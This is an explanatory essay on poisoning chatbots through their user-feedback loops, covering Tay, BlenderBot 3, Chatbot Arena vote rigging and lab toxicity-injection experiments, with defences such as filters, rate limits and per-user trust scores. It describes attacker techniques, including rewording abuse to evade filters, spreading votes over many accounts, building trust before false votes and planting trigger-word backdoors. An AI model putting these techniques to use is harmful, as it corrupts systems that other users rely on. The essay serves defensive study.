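# Poisoning a chatbot through its feedback loop, and the defences against it

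## How a chatbot learns from its users, and where an attacker can enter

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that writes its reply piece by piece. The network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine the odds of each next piece. Developers set the weights before release, but many keep adjusting the chatbot afterwards, partly with data from its users. In this feedback loop, the developer collects users' conversations, votes or choices and uses them to change the chatbot those users meet next. Anyone who can talk to the chatbot can put data into the loop, and some people will do so with bad intent. Security researchers use the term poisoning for supplying data to a learning system in order to change what it learns. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and quickly removed after hostile users fed it abuse.

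Loops of this kind are now normal. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. All six companies appear to train on their users' chats by default. Anthropic adopted this default late, with its policy of August 2025, which replaced a setting that users had to switch on with one that they have to switch off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Privacy policies disclose what a company may do with a chat but very little about how its systems then handle it. Those details have to come from research papers and the few developers who have described their own systems.

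### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a letter, reads the result and presses the thumbs-up button. The conversation is raw material for training, and the vote is a signal, which is anything the developer treats as evidence that a reply was good or bad. Other user actions can also be signals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocompletion model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. The model receives over 400 million requests a day.

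A chatbot can also learn from the user's own words. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studies dialog-based learning, in which the developer periodically trains the chatbot to imitate what people said to it. The developer uses only the human turns, so that training doesn't reinforce the bot's existing mistakes. But this means that an insult typed by a user enters the training data as a reply to imitate.

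The provider then collects conversations for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, but if a user who has opted out rates a reply, it may still train on the entire conversation.

Before training, the developer filters the pool. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in it. A dialog-based learner may use a second model to predict the quality of each response and drop the poor ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses a feedback loop with simulated users, and its filter keeps only the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

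The examples a filter drops can affect training as much as the ones it keeps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an accidental case at Cursor, whose coding assistant Composer issues commands ("tool calls") to read files or run programs. The team discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore never received a penalty for an invalid call, and training pushed it towards making them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

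Then the developer computes the update, tests the result and releases it. For Composer, Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs the new version against a set of evaluations to catch significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the next round of data comes from people using it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. For its autocompletion model, Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and gather the data for the next step. Most other providers, by Cursor's account, release a new model only every few months.

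### What an update can change

The broadest kind of update changes the model's weights, either all of them or a small added set, so it can alter anything the chatbot does. When the update uses votes, the usual method is preference tuning, which makes responses rated well more likely and those rated badly less likely. Two variants recur in the poisoning literature. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad, which is the kind of data a thumbs button produces.

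Both start from the same quantity, here in the notation of Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π_ref(y | x) the probability under a reference model, normally a copy from before the update. The value is zero when training has changed nothing and positive when the response has become more likely. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, DPO minimizes

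−log σ( β [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how soon the pressure eases off as the gap widens. Notice that only the gap counts. DPO can succeed on its own terms while the preferred response remains improbable.

A developer can also use the votes to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. The chatbot then generates responses, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. In this setup, poisoned votes affect the chatbot indirectly, by distorting the reward model, which also scores responses to prompts the attacker never typed.

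The narrowest update changes only style parameters, which are numbers that each set one trait of the chatbot's manner, such as length, warmth or formality. The developer measures what users seem to want and adjusts the numbers to match, without changing the model's weights. An attacker who gains control of the warmth setting can make the chatbot gushing or cold for everyone, but cannot use the setting to teach it a false fact.

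A chatbot with memory stores details about one user and uses them in that user's later conversations, so someone who fills it with nonsense mostly harms their own conversations. Shared learning, by contrast, changes the responses other users get. OpenAI treats memory and training as separate uses of a chat, and its Temporary Chat mode creates no memories and supplies no training data.

### What the attacker controls

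A hostile user chooses the prompts, the votes, the number of accounts and the timing, but does not write the model's replies and cannot change the training code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by capabilities like these. In its terms, the hostile user has query access and controls part of the training data, while the developer controls the model and the source code.

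An attacker's lack of control over the chatbot's replies matters more for some feedback signals than for others. In the vote-based loop that Hillel and colleagues study, the attacker picks the prompt and the rating, but the model always generates the response. He must therefore get the model to produce the text he wants before he can reward it. Even so, votes alone can change a model's factual claims. The lack of control matters much less in dialog-based learning, because the training targets are the user's own sentences. Weeks and colleagues still count it as a constraint that their attacker controls only one side of each conversation and takes part in only some of the conversations.

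The attacker's share is the fraction of the data used in an update that comes from hostile users. It depends partly on the number of accounts the attacker runs. These accounts don't need people behind them. Weeks and colleagues ran theirs with automated agents that used language models to write the hostile turns. The share also depends on which data the loop uses, so any figure for it needs to specify that data. Suppose honest users hold 1,000,000 conversations between two updates and an attacker's accounts hold 10,000. If the developer trains on all of them, the attacker's share is about 1%. If the developer trains only on rated conversations, and honest users rate one in a hundred while the attacker rates every one, each side supplies 10,000 and the attacker's share is half.

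Because the loop repeats, an attacker can adapt between updates. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, distinguish a static attacker, who corrupts a dataset once before training, from a dynamic one, who watches each update and chooses the next poisoned data accordingly. Their dynamic attacker sees the algorithm's full history, which is more than a real user would see. They acknowledge that this may seem unrealistic, but assume it because they want guarantees against the worst case. A real attacker can at least talk to each new release and check whether his data had any effect. He can do this several times a day if the model is updated every five hours, but only a handful of times a year if named releases come every few months.

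An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the poisoned data to get past it, for instance by rewording abuse until a filter no longer detects it. A patient attacker poisons the data only slightly but over a long period, so that no single update looks unusual. The same attacker can be both adaptive and patient.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest attacks aim to make a chatbot ruder, or just worse, whatever anyone asks it. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows in a model's standard performance metrics because the damage is so broad. Weeks and colleagues call it indiscriminate injection and classify Tay as an example.

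A second attacker may want to change one trait or belief of the chatbot and leave the rest intact. For example, the attacker might make it more flattering, or get it to repeat a false story about one company's shares. This roughly matches what NIST calls targeted poisoning, which it defines for predictive systems as changing the output on a small number of chosen inputs. A broad evaluation can miss such a change because few of its questions test for it.

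The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The idea comes from image recognition. In 2017, BadNets added a small patch to some training pictures and relabelled them, and the trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. In a chatbot, the trigger may be a phrase or a whole topic. Users can unknowingly set it off by raising the topic, and in an open forum the attacker can use the phrase in the conversation himself. The chatbot behaves normally without the trigger, so the backdoor is hard to find with ordinary testing.

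Backdoors in chatbots are possible but not easy to plant. Weeks and colleagues found it harder to reach high success rates in dialog-based learning than others had with classifiers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned so that the model would express a negative stance towards AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The unwanted behaviour increased in both models tested, and both still improved on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the attack often failed on new prompts. One explanation the experimenters offer follows from the formula above. DPO trains the model to make the poisoned response more likely relative to its rival, which may still leave it unlikely. The experimenters also placed pairs directly in the training set, which ordinary users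 cannot do.

A model's weights can encode a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase is used. A style parameter, such as a single warmth setting that applies to every user, cannot encode that condition, so the threat is that an attacker raises or lowers it for everyone.

### Four defences, and the step where each acts

Exclusion happens at the filtering step, between collection and update. The developer leaves out of the training data any conversations that an automatic filter or a reviewer has flagged as abusive or suspect, and may also leave out everything from users it distrusts. NIST lists this under training data sanitization, which relies on poisoned samples looking different from ordinary ones. The developer can also test samples without judging their content, by looking for statistical outliers or by training with and without a given sample and rejecting it if including it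 lowers accuracy. A filter that blocks a toxic reply just before the user sees it is a different defence, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Flagged conversations may still be used for training. Anthropic's terms, which ConductAtlas quotes in *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, permit the company to train on material flagged for safety review to better detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. A conversation excluded from the data that shapes the chatbot's manner can therefore still be used to train its filters.

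The other three defences act at the update step and are easiest to define for a single style parameter, such as warmth. Suppose warmth ranges from 0 to 1 and is currently 0.50, and the latest round of feedback gives a measurement of 0.90.

Exponential smoothing moves the value by a fixed fraction of the distance to each new measurement:

new value = old value + a × (measurement − old value)

The fraction a lies between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, warmth goes from 0.50 to 0.54. Older measurements count for gradually less. The newest has a weight of a, the one before it a(1 − a), and the one before that a(1 − a)², which here gives 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Bose and colleagues analyse a rule of the same form, but they write the fraction as η and add random noise as a further defence.

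A rate limit caps how much a parameter can change in one update. If the limit is 0.02, the smoothed proposal of 0.54 becomes 0.52. Unlike smoothing, which shrinks every change by the same proportion, a rate limit reduces only the changes that exceed it.

A hard bound is a fixed minimum or maximum that the parameter may never pass, however many updates it receives. The developer can set it as a distance from an anchor, which is a fixed, approved reference setting. With an anchor of 0.50 and a permitted distance of 0.10, warmth always stays between 0.40 and 0.60. If the developer measured the 0.10 from last week's value instead, the bound would become a second rate limit.

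Weights are harder to constrain, because no single weight represents warmth or a belief about a company. The closest equivalent to an anchor is the reference model in preference tuning, which penalises the model for moving away from the reference but sets no hard limit on how far it can go. If a developer repeats the loop and uses each new release as the next reference, the anchor also moves each time.

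## Tay and BlenderBot 3: two public chatbots that met hostile users

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets later. The bot was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and wrote in the style of a teenage girl. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, and within hours Tay was posting similar ones to other people. Researchers, including Weeks and colleagues, often cite the case as a plain example of poisoning, but the public evidence doesn't settle how much, if anything, Tay learned from its abusers.

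### Three ways to get an offensive tweet out of Tay

Many of the worst tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat an offensive sentence, which it then posted. Repeating a sentence requires no learning. Tay would have done the same for its very first user, and it could have gone back to harmless chat straight afterwards. Microsoft has never said whether it built in the repeating function or Tay learned it from conversations.

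Tay may also have adapted to individual users. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations with each user to tailor its speech to that person. A user who filled this record with abuse might then have received abuse in return. As described earlier, this kind of memory mostly affects the person who supplied it, but on Twitter everyone else could read the reply.

The remaining possibility is that the abuse poisoned Tay's replies to everybody, and some tweets fit this. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" without being told to repeat it. But Tay could have picked up the claim from that day's abuse, from the same user's earlier messages, or from the public data that Microsoft trained it on before the launch. To tell these apart, someone would have had to ask Tay the same question from a fresh account at launch and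 again some hours later. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as parroting users at first and later generating offensive tweets of its own. That order could mean that Tay was learning from the abuse or that users were getting better at provoking it.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made a "critical oversight" for one specific attack. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", without saying what the vulnerability was. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits the repeating function at least as well as corrupted training data. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had expected the AI to improve through increased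 interaction. So the company did intend some kind of feedback loop, but it never disclosed how conversations entered that loop, whether any update ran during those 16 hours, or how many accounts took part in the attack.

Excluding every abusive conversation from Tay's training data would not have stopped its "repeat after me" tweets, and neither would smoothing, rate limits or hard bounds. The fix is to remove the repeat function or to check what the bot is about to post.

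Tay's successor Zo, which Microsoft released in December 2016, relied heavily on avoiding topics. This extended a method used in Tay, which gave canned answers on a few sensitive subjects. Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether the user's remark was hostile, friendly or neutral, though it would talk about Christianity. The method didn't fully work. In 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Qur'an was violent. Blocking topics also doesn't help a developer decide which users to learn from.

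### BlenderBot 3 and its feedback buttons

Meta took up that question six years later, much more openly. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that users could give any message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as off-topic, nonsensical or rude, and describe the problem in their own words. Meta planned to retrain the model repeatedly on this feedback. It asked users to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, but did not rely on that promise. Its learning methods would filter out suspicious feedback or give it less weight, partly by judging each user's behaviour across conversations.

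Within days of the bot's release, Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that it had repeated Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. On 8 August, Meta AI said it had collected 70,000 conversations, which it "will use" to improve the bot. Because Meta had not yet retrained the bot on them, poisoned feedback did not cause these early offensive replies, though they resembled Tay's. The model could already produce such replies, and search results and users' prompts also influenced what it said. Users had flagged 0.11% of the rated responses as inappropriate.

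### Scoring examples or scoring users

The method for telling helpful users ("helpers") from hostile ones ("trolls") comes from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They test it on a smaller task than training a whole chatbot, which is training a classifier to mark messages as safe or unsafe. Users supply both the messages and the labels, and some deliberately give false labels.

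All but one of their methods start with the same cross-check. The developer splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that example's label. The developer then treats any label that differs from its prediction as suspect.

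The simplest defence is to judge each example separately and either remove suspect examples or flip their labels. A softer alternative skips the cross-check and mixes the user's label with the model's prediction during training.

Scoring users draws on more evidence. If a user has labelled ten messages and the model disagrees with eight, the other two deserve some doubt as well. The harshest version removes everything from any user whose rate of disagreement exceeds a threshold. A combined version removes the worst users completely and then removes individual suspect examples from everyone else. The third version, called Soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"), calculates a score for each example x:

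score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over the user's other examples, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the example relative to the user's record. The developer removes examples that score below a cutoff. Suppose two users mark the same borderline message as safe, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. With α at 0.5, the example scores 0.75 if the first user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if the second user's average 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the developer keeps the first user's label and removes the second's.

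To test these methods, Ju and colleagues started from 30,000 messages that paid workers had written and labelled, so the correct labels were known. To make the task hard, they drew only 200 messages for training in each run. They divided these among simulated users, about ten each, and made half the users trolls. The basic troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Other types labelled at random, marked everything safe or marked everything unsafe. The "gaslight troll" supplied only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a classifier to recognise, and always marked them safe. The table gives the classifier's error on clean test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

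| Method | No trolls | Wrong labels | Random labels | All marked safe | All marked unsafe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Remove users, then examples | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
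| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Against the basic troll, removing whole users worked less well than removing single examples, because it also discarded the troll's occasional correct labels. The combined method did best, cutting the error from 31% to 12%. It caught 83% of the false labels in that setting, but only 54% of the examples it removed were falsely labelled. A developer with millions of votes can probably spare that much good data, but losing it hurts a developer with only 200 examples.

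Against gaslight trolls, every method based on the cross-check made the classifier worse than no defence. Removing suspect users eliminated 63% of the false labels and no correct ones, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these hard messages. That explains why the cross-check struggles, but not why removing so many false labels should raise the error. They call the setting realistic and leave it to future work.

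Another weakness of the cross-check is that its model is also trained on the trolls' labels. When half of all labels were wrong, ordinary training produced a classifier no better than chance. If most labels were false, the check would presumably start to accept the trolls and reject the helpers. It therefore needs either more honest users than hostile ones in the data that reaches it, or an outside source of trusted labels.

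Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on real conversations from BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 527 user messages from 81 conversations, and Soft PURR identified the poor ones better than a method that scored each message alone. This supports the idea that users who send bad messages tend to send more of them. But the messages had no votes, so the researchers scored them with an existing safety classifier. The test therefore doesn't show whether Soft PURR can detect a polite user who votes dishonestly.

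### What the live votes were worth

In the larger study of the deployment, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they describe as fairly arbitrary. About 26% of the conversations met this definition. Three paid workers rated each message in a sample. They judged 75% of the human messages to be good in standard conversations, against 46% in adversarial ones. The gap was smaller for the bot's messages, with 86% judged good in standard conversations and 77% in adversarial ones.

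Some hostile users may have voted honestly. In adversarial conversations, the paid workers approved of 81% of the bot messages that users had liked, compared with 77% of those that had received no vote. In standard conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. A like therefore still indicated a better message in adversarial conversations, though less strongly than in standard ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback may be genuine. A developer who discards every abusive conversation will also lose some honest votes, including votes on how the bot responds to abuse.

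Ordinary users' votes were often unreliable. The paid workers rated as good 53% of the bot messages that users had marked as nonsensical. People disagree about what makes a good reply, so a method that treats disagreement with a model as a sign of sabotage will misclassify some honest users.

This may be why scoring trust by user helped only slightly on the real votes. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs from the public, and it agreed with unanimous paid workers 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose votes too often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained instead on 22,928 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, and combining those labels with the cleaned public votes reached 89.2%. In this deployment, using a modest number of trusted labels improved agreement much more than sorting the untrusted ones better. These results don't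 show how the sorting would perform against an organised attack, since the data may not have contained one.

The study also tried dialog-based learning, which is how people usually imagine Tay learned. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version of the bot on all the human messages, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 83% to 79%. When they instead used the reward model to label the bot's own messages, and trained the bot towards the good ones and away from the bad, the share rose to 90%. That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the same reward model labelled the training data and rated the results. Human evaluators rated 94.4% of replies from the final system, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

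### Many accounts, and good behaviour first

Assigning trust by user assumes that each account belongs to one person and that its past behaviour predicts its next vote. An attacker can break either assumption.

An attacker who casts 1,000 false votes from one account leaves a record that stands out. If the attacker spreads them over 1,000 accounts, each account has only one vote, and Soft PURR has no other examples from that account to average. The developer then has to choose a default score for new users. A generous default accepts the attacker's votes, while a harsh one discards votes from honest people who vote rarely. There would be many such people, since 81% of conversations in BlenderBot 3's data contained no vote.

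An attacker can also build trust with uncontroversial votes before casting false ones. If the developer removes users whose votes disagree with the model more than 30% of the time, an account with 70 uncontroversial votes can add 30 false ones and stay within the limit. The combined method would still check each false vote, so each would also have to look plausible. The main experiments by Ju and colleagues don't cover this strategy. Their trolls misbehave at a fixed high rate from the start, don't react to the defence, and take part in only one round of training.

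### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

Two studies from 2025 quantify attacks of this kind on a leaderboard rather than on a chatbot's training data. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names and converts all the votes into Bradley-Terry scores, which are ratings chosen so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. Votes on the site change a model's rank, not its behaviour, so the studies' vote counts don't carry over directly to preference tuning. But the site faces the same problem of strangers voting through easily created accounts.

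Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that hiding the models' names gives little protection. A simple classifier that counts the words in a reply could usually tell whether a chosen model had written it, with over 95% accuracy on the best prompts. They then added simulated attacks to real past votes. The simulated attacker asks a question, votes for the target model if it appears, and otherwise does not vote.

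Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. That model already had 47,703, so the attacker's share of its votes would be about 6%. Lifting the 129th-ranked model four places took only 381 votes, because it had few already. Most one-place moves among the top five needed fewer than 1,000 votes.

The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 interactions, because the target model appears in only a small fraction of the pairings. An attacker using an ordinary chatbot does not have this difficulty, since every reply comes from the target model.

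Huang and colleagues also give a formula for what an attack costs:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (price of an action) + (cost of the classifier)

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. If the site has no protection, one free account is enough, and the classifier is the only real expense, at about $440. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and its developers worked with the researchers to add logins and further checks. They said they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

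Account checks make each account more expensive for an attacker. If a login requires a phone number or an established social media profile, most honest users already have one, but an attacker must acquire thousands. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. A per-account limit lowers m, so the attacker needs more accounts. To make 206,000 interactions, he needs 412 accounts if the limit is 500 per account, and 4,120 if it is 50. His total cost is the number of accounts multiplied by the price of each, so a strict limit achieves little if new accounts are free.

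Huang and colleagues propose limiting how many interactions each account can make in a given period, and suggest setting the limit near what a typical honest user does. But if the limit is 50 a day, an attacker who spreads the work over 30 days gets 1,500 interactions from each account and needs only 138 accounts. A daily limit therefore slows a patient attacker without making the attack much more expensive, unless the site also caps each account's total or catches the accounts before the attack is finished.

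Huang and colleagues propose catching them by comparing each account's votes with the pattern expected of honest users, and flagging accounts whose votes would be very unlikely under that pattern. This works against an attacker who votes at random when the target model is absent, but not against one who looks up the public ranking and votes for the higher-ranked model in those cases. The site could publish slightly falsified rankings to mislead that attacker, but they would mislead everyone else too. The researchers accept that a rich enough attacker could hire many people to vote, and aim only to make attacks more expensive. Their figures for account checks and limits come from a cost model, not from a trial on the live site.

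Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to waste fewer interactions. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still help the target, for example by pulling down a close rival. Their attacker identifies both models in every pairing and casts whichever vote helps the target most. In simulations with 20,000 new votes, this lifted a target by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. They report that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. Their votes are equivalent to the other study's interactions, so this is a large reduction.

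Min and colleagues' result also weakens one of the more promising defences. Huang and colleagues had suggested ignoring votes on prompts that someone had used before, so that an attacker would have to train a new classifier for every prompt. At about $2.20 each, that would cost roughly $450,000 for 206,000 interactions. But Min and colleagues trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart, and the attack still worked on prompts that weren't in its training data. If that holds for the full leaderboard, the attacker can avoid most of this cost.

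In tests of user-level detection, suspending accounts that cast the same vote 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent, but he could escape suspension by varying those votes. Comparing each account's votes with honest voting patterns caught one form of the stronger attack. But when the attacker cast about 20% of his votes normally, the detection rate dropped to 20%, and he lost less than 15% of his gain in rank.

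Since an attacker with many accounts can stay below any per-user threshold, Min and colleagues also tried a filter that ignores who cast the vote. It discards a vote for the weaker model whenever past results give the stronger one more than a set chance of winning. With that chance set at 70%, the strictest level they tested, the attack still gained six or seven places, down from about ten. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model wins 75% of its contests against another, the filter throws out the quarter of honest votes that go to the weaker model.

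## Leaving out flagged conversations: a test with toxic users

Excluding abusive conversations should help most in dialog-based learning, where a user's insult can become a reply that the chatbot learns to imitate. Weeks and colleagues trained two small chatbots this way in the laboratory, using conversations with automated users, some of them hostile. A toxicity filter prevented most of the harm unless the attacker tried to evade it, in which case much of the harm returned.

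### The experiment

The smaller chatbot had 140 million parameters, and the team trained it on about 13,000 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. The larger one was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, a predecessor of BlenderBot 3. Its developers had trained it on conversations that emphasised empathy, personality and knowledge.

Testing abuse on real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable, so the team used other chatbots as the honest users and language-model agents as the hostile ones. For each of the two chatbots, the team generated 24,000 conversations of ten turns. Only the users' turns were training targets, which gave 120,000 examples per chatbot, each pairing a user's reply with the three turns before it. The team then trained five copies of each chatbot on random halves of the examples and averaged the results.

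The hostile agents took part in between 1% and 40% of the conversations and made every turn they controlled abusive. After training, the team sent each copy 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic messages and used a classifier to count the toxic replies. The classifier rarely raised false alarms, but in its own tests it missed about a third of toxic comments, so the true rates are probably higher than the reported ones. The smaller chatbot gave these results with no defence:

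| Poisoned conversations | Toxic replies to harmless messages | Toxic replies to toxic messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% |

A small amount of poisoning made the chatbot answer abuse with abuse. Making it abusive towards polite users took far more poisoning, and the insults had to fit the conversation. When the agents picked insults at random from a collection of tweets, the chatbot replied abusively to only 1.5% of harmless messages at the 30% poisoning level.

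### Filters before training and before replying

The main defence runs each example through a toxicity classifier before training and drops only the flagged exchanges, keeping the rest of the conversation. The team tried it with its own classifier and with Perspective, a moderation service from Google. The team also tried adding a second filter at reply time, where the chatbot drafts 20 replies and discards any that the classifier flags. Another method keeps the toxic examples but labels them as toxic during training, then asks the chatbot for a "clean" reply. The next table gives the smaller chatbot's rate of toxic replies when 30% of conversations were poisoned.

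| Defence | Harmless messages | Harmless messages, adaptive attacker | Toxic messages | Toxic messages, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.7% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Training filter | 0.0% | 8.0% | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Training filter (Perspective) | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Training and reply filters | 0.0% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Labelling | 0.1% | 7.3% | 6.6% | 33.5% |

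The adaptive attacker reworded the abuse so that a filter was less likely to detect it. The reworded abuse was only slightly less effective at poisoning an undefended chatbot, and far more effective against a filtered one. The reply filter halved the remaining toxic replies, but the chatbot had still learned the abuse.

The results against the ordinary attacker probably overstate how well the team's own filter works. The same classifier filtered the training data, graded the replies and helped to pick the most toxic insults for the attack, so it would tend to miss the same kinds of abuse as a grader that it missed as a filter. Using Perspective as the filter gives a more independent test, and it left almost twice as many toxic replies to toxic messages as the team's filter did. This was even after the team lowered Perspective's cutoff, because at the recommended setting it caught only 17.3%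 of the abuse.

The larger chatbot resisted poisoning better. At 30% poison and with no defence, it gave toxic replies to 7.6% of harmless messages and 40.1% of toxic ones. With a training filter and an adaptive attacker, these rates fell to 1.6% and 15.8%. Weeks and colleagues suspect that the larger chatbot's training on empathetic conversations protected it. This is plausible, but the two chatbots also differ in size and design, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

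The team also planted backdoors triggered by a single word. At 30% poison, the smaller chatbot gave toxic replies to 89.6% of harmless messages containing the trigger and to 3.3% of those without it. The larger chatbot's rate with the trigger was only 2.2%, but it rose to 99.5% when the injected insults were repetitive, which also makes them easier for a developer to spot.

Filtering worked even better against backdoors than against general toxicity. It cut the rate of toxic replies to trigger messages to 0.02% in both chatbots, because the filter only has to remove enough examples to break the link between the trigger and the abuse. The adaptive attacker raised the rate to 46.6% in the smaller chatbot but only 2.8% in the larger, where the filter caught most of the reworded abuse.

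### How much poison a filter leaves

Let e be the attacker's share before filtering, r the fraction of the poison that the filter catches (its hit rate), and f the fraction of honest data that it wrongly removes. The attacker's share of what remains is

share left = e(1 − r) / [ e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f) ]

The numerator is the poison the filter missed, and the denominator is everything it kept. With e = 5% and f = 2%, a filter that catches 90% of the poison reduces its share of the data to 0.5%. A filter that catches 20%, slightly more than Perspective caught at its recommended cutoff, reduces it only to 4.1%.

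The result depends mainly on the fraction of poison the filter misses. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 95% halves the remaining poison, while raising it from 20% to 25% cuts it by only about 6%. If a filter removes honest data at a higher rate than poison, the attacker's share of the remaining data goes up.

In the 2023 experiment, the team's filter caught 96.7% of the abuse aimed at the smaller chatbot. A filter trained only on insults, and not on threats or other kinds of abuse, caught 70.1%. If the attacker's share of the data starts at 30% and neither filter removes honest data, that share falls to 1.4% with the first filter and 11.4% with the second. A developer who guesses wrong about the kind of abuse to expect can therefore end up with about eight times the share of poisoned data.

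Even a small share of poison left after filtering can do harm. In the undefended results above, cutting the poison from 10% to 1% reduced toxic replies to toxic messages only from 37.8% to 9.6%. Preference tuning seems to behave similarly. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a set of poisoning tests for preference tuning, showed a log-linear effect, meaning that each tenfold increase in the poison's share adds roughly the same amount to its effect. If that holds, a filter that cuts the share from 5% to 0.5% removes much less than nine-tenths of the harm.

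*SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, and 0.5% is the share left in the better of the two worked cases above. But the attacker there inserted preference data directly, which ordinary users cannot do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites theoretical work by Nika and colleagues showing that an attacker who adds pairs to an existing preference dataset may need a large number of them. So no single percentage is safe for every loop, and a developer would have to measure the effect of the remaining poison on its own model.

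### Tests on larger models

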